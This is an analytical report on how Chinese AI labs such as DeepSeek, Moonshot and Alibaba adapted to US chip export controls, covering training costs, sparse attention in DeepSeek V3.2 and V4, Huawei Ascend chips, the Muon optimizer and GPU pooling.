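The H800 probably influenced how DeepSeek arranged the training of V3. Slow links between chips seem to prompt this kind of engineering even when a lab has chosen them to save money, and DeepSeek's team already had practice at it by 2022.

### What V3 cost

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the stage that turns it into a usable assistant. The total of 2.788 million hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

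The figures are consistent with each other. At 250 billion FLOP per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, which over 2.664 million chip-hours also gives 3.7 × 10^24. That speed is about 39% of the chip's rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a large training run, so the figures are plausible even though they all come from DeepSeek.

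The $5.576 million covers only the official training run and, as DeepSeek states in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, excludes earlier research and experiments. Allen (2025) said in his testimony to Congress, *DeepSeek*, that the figure also leaves out post-training, but it does include the 5,000 GPU hours spent on it. It leaves out the cost of the R1-type model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training, as well as salaries, data and the computers that serve users.

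DeepSeek tested 8-bit training by training a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. At V2's 155 billion FLOP per token, the two runs would take about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the compute used for V3's entire pre-training. This tested one method at one model size, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many similar tests it ran, so the compute used in the final run is a poor guide to how much a lab needs to develop a model like V3.

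### R1

DeepSeek built R1 from the pre-trained V3. It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. Simple rules checked whether each answer was correct and in the right format.

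A common older method trains a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization, compares the 16 answers with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training shifts the model toward the correct answers. R1-Zero's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

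R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU hours, training R1 took 41,000, and preparing the training data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU hour, the total is $294,000, which excludes the cost of training V3 and of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s.

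DeepSeek's method saves compute on any chip, not just the H800. The American lab OpenAI had already released a reasoning model, o1, months before R1.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek has acknowledged 2,048 H800s for V3 and the older cluster of 10,000 A100s. In early 2025, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Hopper chips, according to CSIS. The estimate included at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, and put spending on servers at $1.63 billion.

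Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it owned. Some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on H100s. The analyst Ben Thompson replied that DeepSeek's methods make the most sense on chips with slow links between them, such as the H800. His point is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it does not show what other chips the company owned.

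If the estimate is right, DeepSeek was not very short of chips. An H20 has about 15% of the computing power of an H100, so the 50,000 chips would equal roughly 24,500 H100s, enough to complete V3's final training run in five days. DeepSeek would have had plenty of computing power left for experiments, and V3 would be a weak example of what a lab can do under scarcity. DeepSeek would still have had far less computing power than the largest American cluster, which had 200,000 H100s in early 2025.

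### Whether the shortage caused the innovation

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" because engineers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well. It argued that DeepSeek's engineers looked for efficient methods because they could not rely on sheer computing power. It expected them to be even more formidable once China makes its own advanced chips.

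John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET were more cautious, writing that the constraints "likely catalysed some of these innovations", such as memory management and synthetic data (training data that AI models write). Memory management fits the evidence, since DeepSeek had to save memory to avoid tensor parallelism, but synthetic data has no obvious connection to the H800. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) also credits the constraints with some of the innovation, alongside clever chip purchases and in-house expertise.

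These arguments show that DeepSeek had a motive, and V3's training setup shows that the motive had some effect. Neither shows that DeepSeek found more than it would have with plenty of chips. American labs publish much less, so this evidence also doesn't show whether they had neglected these methods. CSIS reports that some of DeepSeek's innovations were new, but that American companies had already discovered others and kept them private.

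In an essay that January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's gains were on the normal trend. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Willison, 2025) quotes him describing a field that constantly finds ways to make models more efficient. Kowatek's news story *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal lower cost. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, he put the cost of training one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

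Amodei runs a competitor and had been campaigning for stricter controls, but we can use his numbers to check roughly whether V3 was ahead of the efficiency trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an equally good model seven to ten months later should cost $7–11 million if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or $13–17 million if it improves 2.7-fold. V3's final run cost $5.6 million, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend by a factor of 1.2 to 3. If Sonnet cost $20 million, the sixfold rate gives $4.5–7 million, and V3 is on the trend.

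Amodei may also have counted costs differently from DeepSeek, so the check can't rule out a modest extra gain. It does rule out that DeepSeek suddenly made AI dozens of times cheaper. Even a threefold lead over the trend would not show that scarcity caused it, because talented researchers could also have produced it.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), agree that the gains were normal and add that scarcity also holds innovation back, because labs need chips to test ideas. DeepSeek's practice supports them. Its engineers tried each technique on small models first, because thorough tests at full size required too much compute, and then combined them in a single large run. Labs with more chips also start small, but they can run more tests at larger sizes.

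Lin and Heim also argue that if having less compute led to better innovation, poorly equipped startups would lead the field. This is a good argument against the view that scarcity is an advantage overall, but it does not refute the weaker claim that scarcity led DeepSeek to some useful inventions. The comparison is also imperfect because startups usually lack money and staff as well as chips.

They also point out that DeepSeek got its A100s before the controls and trained V3 on chips that the first version of the rules allowed. If the US government had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek might have had to use something like the H20. V3 therefore shows what a good lab can do with somewhat weakened chips, but gives little evidence of how it would cope with much slower ones.

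Allen instead attributes DeepSeek's skill to its roots in high-speed trading, where firms compete to react to the market fastest and so invest heavily in making their computers and networks efficient. High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. American AI labs told CSIS that they also recruit engineers from such firms. The 2021 cluster supports Allen's account, because the same engineers were already getting good performance from cheap hardware before the controls began.

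High-Flyer's background explains why DeepSeek was good at this work, but does not rule out an effect of the controls. Allen accepts that Chinese firms prioritized efficiency, particularly methods that suit the H800, because it was the most attractive research open to them. He objects that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency, and that China might be further ahead with the chips. His account and the Brookings commentary can therefore both be right about the direction of DeepSeek's research, though they differ on whether the controls helped China.

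### What Liang said about chips

Liang has never described the shortage as a benefit. In July 2024, two months after V2, he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A year earlier he had told an interviewer that High-Flyer had "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible". These statements suggest that DeepSeek wanted more chips than it could get, as the scarcity argument assumes, but also that its methods had not made up for the shortage. However, Liang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, and he was speaking before V3.

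Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute to get the same results. CSIS attributes this to using the H800 instead of the H100, but the two chips do arithmetic equally fast, and the H800's slower links are unlikely to make that much difference. Liang more likely meant that Chinese labs had less efficient methods and training data than the best labs abroad. If so, Chinese labs were still behind in efficiency after almost two years of controls.

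When R1 became popular in early 2025, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran out of computing capacity. Latent attention lets each chip serve more people, but DeepSeek apparently still had too few chips to meet demand.

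## DeepSeek V3.2 and V4: cheaper attention and Huawei chips

Latent attention shrank the KV cache, but DeepSeek's models still compared every new token with every earlier one. These comparisons are a small part of the computation in a 1,000-token chat but most of it in very long texts. Doubling the length doubles both the number of tokens and the number of earlier tokens each is compared with, so the comparison work quadruples. DeepSeek reduced this computation with V3.2 in late 2025 and again with V4 in April 2026. Over the same period, it began to run its models on Ascend chips, which Huawei makes in China.

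### V3.2 selects which tokens to read

V3.2 has a small extra component called the lightning indexer, which decides which earlier tokens deserve full attention. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the indexer gives each earlier token a score:

score = w₁ × max(0, q₁ · k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂ · k) + …

Here k is a short key for the earlier token, each q is a query from one of the indexer's heads, and the weights w depend on the newest token. The layer then runs ordinary attention over only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one in 62.

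The indexer still scores every earlier token, but this takes little computation because it uses few heads and 8-bit numbers. V3.2 reduces computation but saves no memory, because the cache has to keep every token in case it scores highly later.

DeepSeek built V3.2 from the existing V3.1 model instead of training it from scratch. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's full attention. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the amount used to pre-train V3. The new model performed about as well as V3.1 on DeepSeek's benchmarks and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

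### V4 compresses the text first

*IndexCache* (2026) points out that V3.2 runs an indexer in every layer and that, in long texts, these indexers take a significant share of the total attention compute, even though each comparison takes little. V4 reduces that share by merging tokens before the indexer scores them.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that can handle a million tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. In both models, most layers alternate between two kinds of attention.

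The first kind, compressed sparse attention, keeps one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight neighboring tokens, so successive entries overlap, and the model learns to set the weights. An indexer like V3.2's scores the entries, and the layer reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in V4-Pro or 512 in V4-Flash.

Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, into one entry. This leaves few enough entries for the layer to read them all without an indexer. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and the newest ones may not yet belong to a complete group.

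The table shows what one layer does for the newest token after a million earlier ones.

| Attention | Entries stored | Entries the indexer scores | Entries the layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, latent attention | 1,000,000 | none | 1,000,000 |
| V3.2, sparse attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 250,128 | 250,000 | 1,152 |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | 7,940 | none | 7,940 |

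The two savings in compressed sparse attention multiply. Merging leaves a quarter of the entries, and the indexer then picks one in 244 of those, so the layer reads about one entry for every 976 tokens. The 1,024 entries it reads still cover about 4,096 tokens of text, twice as many as V3.2 reads.

V4-Pro's layers read more entries on average than V3.2's, because the heavily compressed layers read everything they store. Most of the saving comes from the indexer. V4-Pro's indexer scores 250,000 entries in every second layer, while V3.2's scores a million in every layer, so it does about an eighth of the work.

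### The saving depends on length

With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its KV cache, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that the cache is 2% of the size it would be under a common older design, but V3.2 is the fairer baseline because DeepSeek was already using it.

We can roughly reproduce the 27% from the dimensions of the two models if we assume their indexers are the same size. A model does about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. The indexer has 64 heads that each compare 128 numbers, which takes 64 × 128 × 2 = 16,384 FLOP per entry. The main attention takes about 270,000 FLOP for each entry it reads. At a million tokens of context, V3.2 does 74 billion FLOP per token with its parameters, 999 billion in the indexer and 35 billion in the main attention, or 1,108 billion in total. V4-Pro does 98, 123 and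 74 billion, or 295 billion, which is 27% of V3.2's total.

The same calculation gives an estimate for shorter texts.

| Length in tokens | V4-Pro's FLOP per token, relative to V3.2 | V4-Pro's cache entries, relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 111% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 27% | 13% |

In a short chat, V4-Pro does slightly more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. It saves memory at every length in the table. V4 also stores smaller entries, which brings the cache close to the reported 10%. The headline figures therefore apply when the model processes a large body of code or works on a task for hours, and much less when it answers a short question.

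V4-Flash takes less compute than V3.2 even in short chats, because it uses about a third as many parameters per token. Before post-training, it beat V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek reports. That gain came more from training than from attention. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3, with better data and a more efficient training algorithm called Muon.

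The compression has some drawbacks. In one of DeepSeek's tests, V4 was noticeably worse at finding details once texts exceeded 128,000 tokens, although it still did well at a million tokens compared with other models. DeepSeek also concedes that the design is rather complicated, because the company kept many components it had already tested.

### The reported failure to train on Ascend chips

Another way to cope with a shortage of Nvidia's chips is to use another company's. In *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, published in the *Financial Times* in August 2025, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to adopt Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January. DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them, but ran into persistent technical problems, failed, and delayed the release.

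SemiWiki's *DeepSeek’s next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* gives more details from the newspaper's report. The chips were less stable than Nvidia's, with slower links and worse software. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but no training run on the chips succeeded. DeepSeek was still working with Huawei to get the finished model to run on Ascend chips.

These details come from anonymous sources, but a later Bloomberg report partly supports them. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, relays Bloomberg's account that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei's chips but had so far relied on Nvidia's for training.

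It makes sense that training would be harder than running a finished model. V3's pre-training kept about 2,000 chips working in step for nearly two months, so one unstable chip or slow link could hold up all the others. A finished model can run on a much smaller group of chips, and if one group fails, the other groups can keep running.

DeepSeek lost months partly because the Chinese government wanted it to switch to Huawei chips. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) notes that news of the delay came days after Beijing warned against buying Nvidia's H20 chips.

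### How V4 runs on Ascend chips

DeepSeek had more success with inference. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, a SemiAnalysis report, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe V4 as the first major open model to run well on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day of its release. On the day V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software could run them properly. Since V4's release, DeepSeek has run part of its paid service for developers on Huawei's chips.

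On the day V4 was released, AMD's software generated only one or two tokens per second for each user. But DeepSeek had reportedly given Huawei several weeks with an early version of V4 without offering the same to Nvidia or AMD, so Huawei's early lead doesn't show that its chips are better than AMD's.

Shan and colleagues say that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with inference on Ascend chips in mind. The smaller KV cache is the most obvious advantage, because high-end memory is scarce in China and limits how many of these chips Huawei can make. Storing the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers also helps. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take about 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits each and about 800 at 4 bits. Huawei's new Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so six chips could hold the parameters instead of twelve.

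V4 is also less limited by slow links between chips. DeepSeek splits the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate for one group while it sends and receives tokens for others. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro does about 132 million FLOP and moves 21,504 bytes, or 6,144 FLOP per byte. The H800's link to other chips in its server carries about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, enough to keep up with 983 trillion FLOP per second, which is two and a half times the speed DeepSeek's chips reached when training V3. InfiniBand, at 50 gigabytes per second, could support only 307 trillion, so links between servers could still slow the chips down.

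DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. The version DeepSeek published is for Nvidia's chips.

Shan and colleagues also analyzed a recording of V4-Flash running on 16 Ascend 950DTs. The chip has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for simpler arithmetic, an engine that moves data between chips, and a small general-purpose processor. Huawei's software runs several of these at once. For example, the shared expert takes no extra time because it runs alongside the other experts. The small processor plans the sparse attention on the chip, which avoids the delay of going through the server's main processor.

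This recording shows that Huawei's software uses the chip well, but not how fast the chip is. Shan and colleagues planned a separate comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200. Without those figures, we can't work out how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek's Ascend chips replace.

The design choices that suit Ascend chips also help on American ones. Among the systems that Shan and colleagues compared, Nvidia's GB300 ran V4 best. On Nvidia's B200, better software increased tokens per unit of electricity by about two thirds within six weeks of V4's release. *DeepSeek-V4* presents attention that needs less compute as a way to let models reason for longer and take on longer tasks, which any lab that sells access to models would want, whether or not it used Huawei chips. The work on Ascend chips is better evidence that the shortage changed DeepSeek's priorities, because a company that could buy all the Nvidia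 chips it wanted would have had little commercial reason to do it.

Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, reports that DeepSeek is also helping to shape Huawei's future chips. DeepSeek may therefore be able to change the chip as well as the model, whereas British engineers had to adapt their machines to Indian cotton as it was.

### Which chips DeepSeek used to train V4

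Some accounts claim that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend chips, others that V4 only runs on them. *DeepSeek-V4* does not settle the question, because it mentions Ascend chips only when discussing the test of the communication method. The sections on training mention a "GPU cluster" without naming a chip.

Some evidence suggests that this cluster used Nvidia chips. DeepSeek calls Huawei's chips NPUs rather than GPUs, and it checked its software against versions written for Nvidia's. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that DeepSeek had so far relied on Nvidia for training. Before V4's release, an unnamed Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained it in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. DeepSeek therefore most likely trained V4 on Nvidia chips, but which Nvidia chips it used is unknown. If they were smuggled chips of the latest generation,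 V4 would be a poor example of innovation under scarcity.

Some of the confusion probably comes from a separate project. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro. That was in June, after DeepSeek had released the model, and post-training usually takes much less compute than pre-training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls the project a leap but adds that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

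DeepSeek's plans are not entirely clear either. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026. One of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT, although Huawei designed that chip for both training and inference.

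### Usage limits and the wait for chips

These savings do not seem to have made up for the shortage. On November 16, 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website began to report new limits, which DeepSeek attributed in its messages to insufficient computing power. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes daily quotas that some people used up in less than two hours. DeepSeek also capped a single input at about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations after a week without activity, or after three days for some users.

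According to the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* (2026), DeepSeek had never limited free users this way before, though it had restricted repeated requests and some file uploads in May. The new US rule on overseas data centers took effect three days after the limits appeared, so it is unlikely to have caused them.

Demand had grown quickly. Yicai's longer report in Chinese gives figures from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models. V4.1 Flash, a newer version of V4-Flash, processed 15.8 trillion tokens there in the week of September 14 and 59.2 trillion in the week of November 9, or 3.7 times as many. At a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token, so it can also process 3.7 times as many tokens with the same number of FLOP. Two months of growth at this rate would use up that whole saving, and the saving is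 smaller at shorter context lengths.

This comparison overstates the growth in total demand. V4.1 Flash was only days old in mid-September, so some of its later growth probably came from users switching from DeepSeek's older models. OpenRouter also handles only part of the traffic, and none from the app. But the app and the paid service compete for the same chips. DeepSeek's status page recorded at least five disruptions between the start of October and mid-November, including a five-hour outage on October 15.

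Efficiency can increase demand, because people use more of something when it becomes cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Attention that needs less compute makes it practical to give a model a large collection of documents or let it work for hours, and such tasks use far more tokens than a short chat. Nobody has measured how much of DeepSeek's growth came from this effect, and some of that growth would have happened anyway as its models improved.

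DeepSeek needed more chips as well as better methods. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, V4-Pro's pre-training used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3's.

Limits on free users are weak evidence of a shortage, because companies with many more chips have them too. DeepSeek's app also has no paid plan, so every additional user costs it money. Limits on its paid service for developers are stronger evidence, because a company with enough chips would have no reason to turn away revenue. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that DeepSeek says scarce high-end compute restricts how much V4-Pro usage it can sell, and that it expects to cut the price sharply once large systems of Ascend 950 chips arrive.

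Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in a data center in Inner Mongolia and would like more. The order could take over a year, because shortages of parts such as memory limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand of these chips in 2026, and it has other customers. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst at the bank Maybank who also puts the wait at more than a year and says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity.

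DeepSeek could not solve its compute shortage with money alone. Yicai reported that it raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, mostly for computing infrastructure. DeepSeek has made Huawei's Ascend chips usable for inference, much as British mills made Indian cotton usable, but Huawei cannot yet make enough of the chips. US controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory worsen the shortage.

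The limits and waits show that the offset was incomplete. They don't show how large it was, because DeepSeek might have made some of the same improvements even with plenty of chips. Its chips can handle far more long texts with V4 than with V3.2, and without these methods DeepSeek would presumably have had to restrict users sooner or more severely.

In July 2026 Liang told investors that his team knew which direction to take and how to train its models, but was held back by a lack of compute. He was raising money for data centers at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But his claim matches what he said two years earlier, before V3, V3.2 and V4 made DeepSeek's models much more efficient.

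## Moonshot's optimizer and Alibaba's pooling of GPUs

A company that is short of chips can invent a better method, adopt someone else's, or stop wasting the chips it has. DeepSeek's models mix inventing and adopting, so it is hard to tell what the shortage contributed to each. Two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, are easier to study. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, adopted a training algorithm called Muon, which DeepSeek later used for V4. Muon came out of a public contest run on chips that Nvidia may not sell to China. Alibaba's cloud division found a way for many models to share AI chips (GPUs) that had been mostly idle.

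### How Muon works

At each training step, the software calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's prediction error. An optimizer then sets how far each parameter moves. The standard optimizer, AdamW, handles each parameter separately. It divides the parameter's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size, so parameters with small gradients still move.

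Most of a model's parameters are arranged in matrices. The optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan and several collaborators published in 2024, updates each matrix as a whole. Any update to a matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and usually a few directions are much stronger than the others. Muon orthogonalizes the update, which means it keeps all the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, so that the model also learns from the weak ones.

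Finding the directions exactly would be too slow. Muon instead multiplies the matrix by itself in a way that turns each strength s into

3.4445 × s − 4.775 × s³ + 2.0315 × s⁵

and does this five times. Two directions that start with strengths of 0.5 and 0.05 end at 0.77 and 0.76. The extra work is small, because the optimizer usually takes only 1–3% as long as the rest of a training step.

Researchers still disagree about why Muon helps. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving the directions of a weight update random or even inverted strengths works as well as giving them equal ones.

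### A contest on eight chips

Muon became known through *modded-nanogpt*, a contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100s and are timed until the model's prediction error on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) lists the May 2026 record as 81.2 seconds, which is 33 times as fast as at the start. Muon's software page, *Muon optimizer*, attributes a 1.35-fold speedup to the switch to Muon.

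The contest's fixed budget is a bit like a shortage, though export controls did not cause the invention of Muon. The budget made it easy to tell which methods work. A researcher can make a new optimizer look good by choosing poor settings for AdamW, but contestants have to beat the previous record. Anyone who could go faster without Muon would have taken the record by removing it. The next twelve records, set by seven different people, all used Muon.

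Short runs also give quick feedback. The person behind most of the 20% improvement in 2025 did not work in AI and experimented in his free time. He valued the steady feedback from the contest and advised others to test many ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which ones would work.

But the contest limits only the length of the run, and entrants can make as many attempts as they can pay for. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports on two AI agents that competed in a related track, where the aim is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. In two weeks they made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200s. They cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. A lab under export controls, by contrast, has a huge final run and few chips left for experiments. The contest therefore shows that a tight target can be productive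 when entrants can run many experiments, but not that a shortage of compute is productive.

### What Moonshot added

Muon lost some of its advantage when Moonshot tried it on larger models and longer runs. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to parameters that grew too large for 16-bit numbers to represent precisely. Moonshot solved this with weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

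Moonshot also found that Muon made smaller changes to the parameters of larger matrices. The typical change is 1/√n, where n is the longer side of the matrix, so it is 0.031 when n is 1,024 but 0.008 when n is 16,384. Moonshot multiplies each update by 0.2 × √n, which makes the typical change 0.2 for every matrix. This is close to AdamW's usual change, so a lab can switch to Muon and keep the settings it tuned for AdamW.

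To measure the saving, Liu and colleagues trained five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for good AdamW settings at each size and reused them for Muon. Then they fitted a curve for each optimizer, where C is training compute:

Muon: error = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: error = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Moonshot's researchers concluded that the Muon optimizer needs about 52% of the compute AdamW needs to reach the same error. But AdamW's error falls slightly faster as compute increases, so the saving should shrink as models grow. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, used roughly 8,500 times as much compute as the largest model in their test. If the fitted curves hold at that scale, Muon would need about 74% of AdamW's compute, though rounding in the published exponents alone could put that figure anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

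Moonshot also used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and trained a second version with AdamW for comparison. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored higher on 10 of 11 benchmarks. Its lead was large on a coding test (37.2 against 29.3) and tiny on a general knowledge test (60.4 against 60.2).

### Smaller gains in later tests

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many new optimizers had beaten poorly tuned versions of AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double AdamW's training speed on a small model. They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, one setting at a time, and measured how much more data AdamW needed to reach the same error. Muon still beat AdamW, but its advantage shrank as the models grew.

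The table translates each result into months of ordinary progress, assuming that algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Speedup over AdamW | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed contest | 0.1 billion | 1.35× | 2.0 months |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 billion | 1.9× | 4.4 months |
| Wen and colleagues, smallest model | 0.1 billion | 1.4× | 2.3 months |
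| Wen and colleagues, largest model | 1.2 billion | 1.1× | 0.6 months |

Wen and colleagues also object that Moonshot compared its Moonlight models partway through training, when the ranking of two optimizers can still change. Their complaint about weak baselines is harder to apply to Moonshot, which searched for good AdamW settings and did not tune Muon separately. Moonshot may still have missed the best AdamW settings. Its learning rate for a model with about 500 million parameters was 0.0009, while Wen and colleagues generally found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked best at that size. This is only weak evidence, because the two teams' models had different shapes.

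Wen and colleagues extrapolated their curves and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. That prediction now looks too pessimistic. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, using up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on both.

Muon's lead in those tests grew with the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update. AdamW did not improve with larger batches. A developer can split a large batch among more chips and finish training sooner, so this advantage is worth most to a lab with many chips. In another benchmark, which Semenov and colleagues ran on one to eight H100s with small batches, two other optimizers did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. So Muon saves compute, but it is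 not especially suited to labs that have little of it.

### Training Kimi K2

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. An online summary, also called *Kimi K2*, says Moonshot used H800s, the restricted chips on which DeepSeek trained V3.

At this size Muon caused a new problem: some attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, grew out of control and threatened to derail the training. Moonshot's solution, described on its Kimi website, checks the largest score after every step and, if it is above a threshold, shrinks the matrices that produce the queries and keys. With a threshold of 100, for example, a score of 400 would lead the software to halve both matrices, which cuts the score to a quarter, or 100. Moonshot calls Muon with this fix MuonClip. *Kimi K2* (2025),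 its technical report, records no sudden jumps in error during the whole run.

K2's pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate, or 2.1 million chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s. Muon saved Moonshot about 200,000 chip-hours if it was 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW, or about 2 million if Moonshot's own figure of 1.9 holds at this scale. Nobody has published a comparison at K2's size, which would require training a second trillion-parameter model.

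### How Aegaeon shares GPUs

Alibaba Cloud sells access to thousands of models, and customers rarely use most of them. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 779 models on about 30,000 of the company's GPUs. The least popular 94% received 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of the GPUs, because each model needs its own GPU memory even when nobody is using it.

One solution is to keep several models on the same GPU, but only two or three fit. Another is to load a model when a request arrives and unload it after the answer is finished. This helps less than one might expect because answers take a long time to write. If each of M models receives λ requests per second and an answer takes T seconds, the average number of models in use is

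M × (1 − e^(−λT))

On Alibaba's service, a typical model got a request every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 such models, about 46 would be in use at any moment, so the company would still need roughly one GPU for every two models.

Aegaeon can interrupt a model in the middle of an answer, load another one and return to the first later. Users don't notice because the GPU generates text faster than they need it to appear. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, three models share a GPU and each can generate a token in 0.025 seconds, while users expect one every 0.1 seconds. Each model runs for 3 seconds and produces 120 tokens, which take 12 seconds to show to a user. Switching among the three takes another 3 seconds in total, so a full round also lasts 12 seconds and each model resumes as its text runs out.

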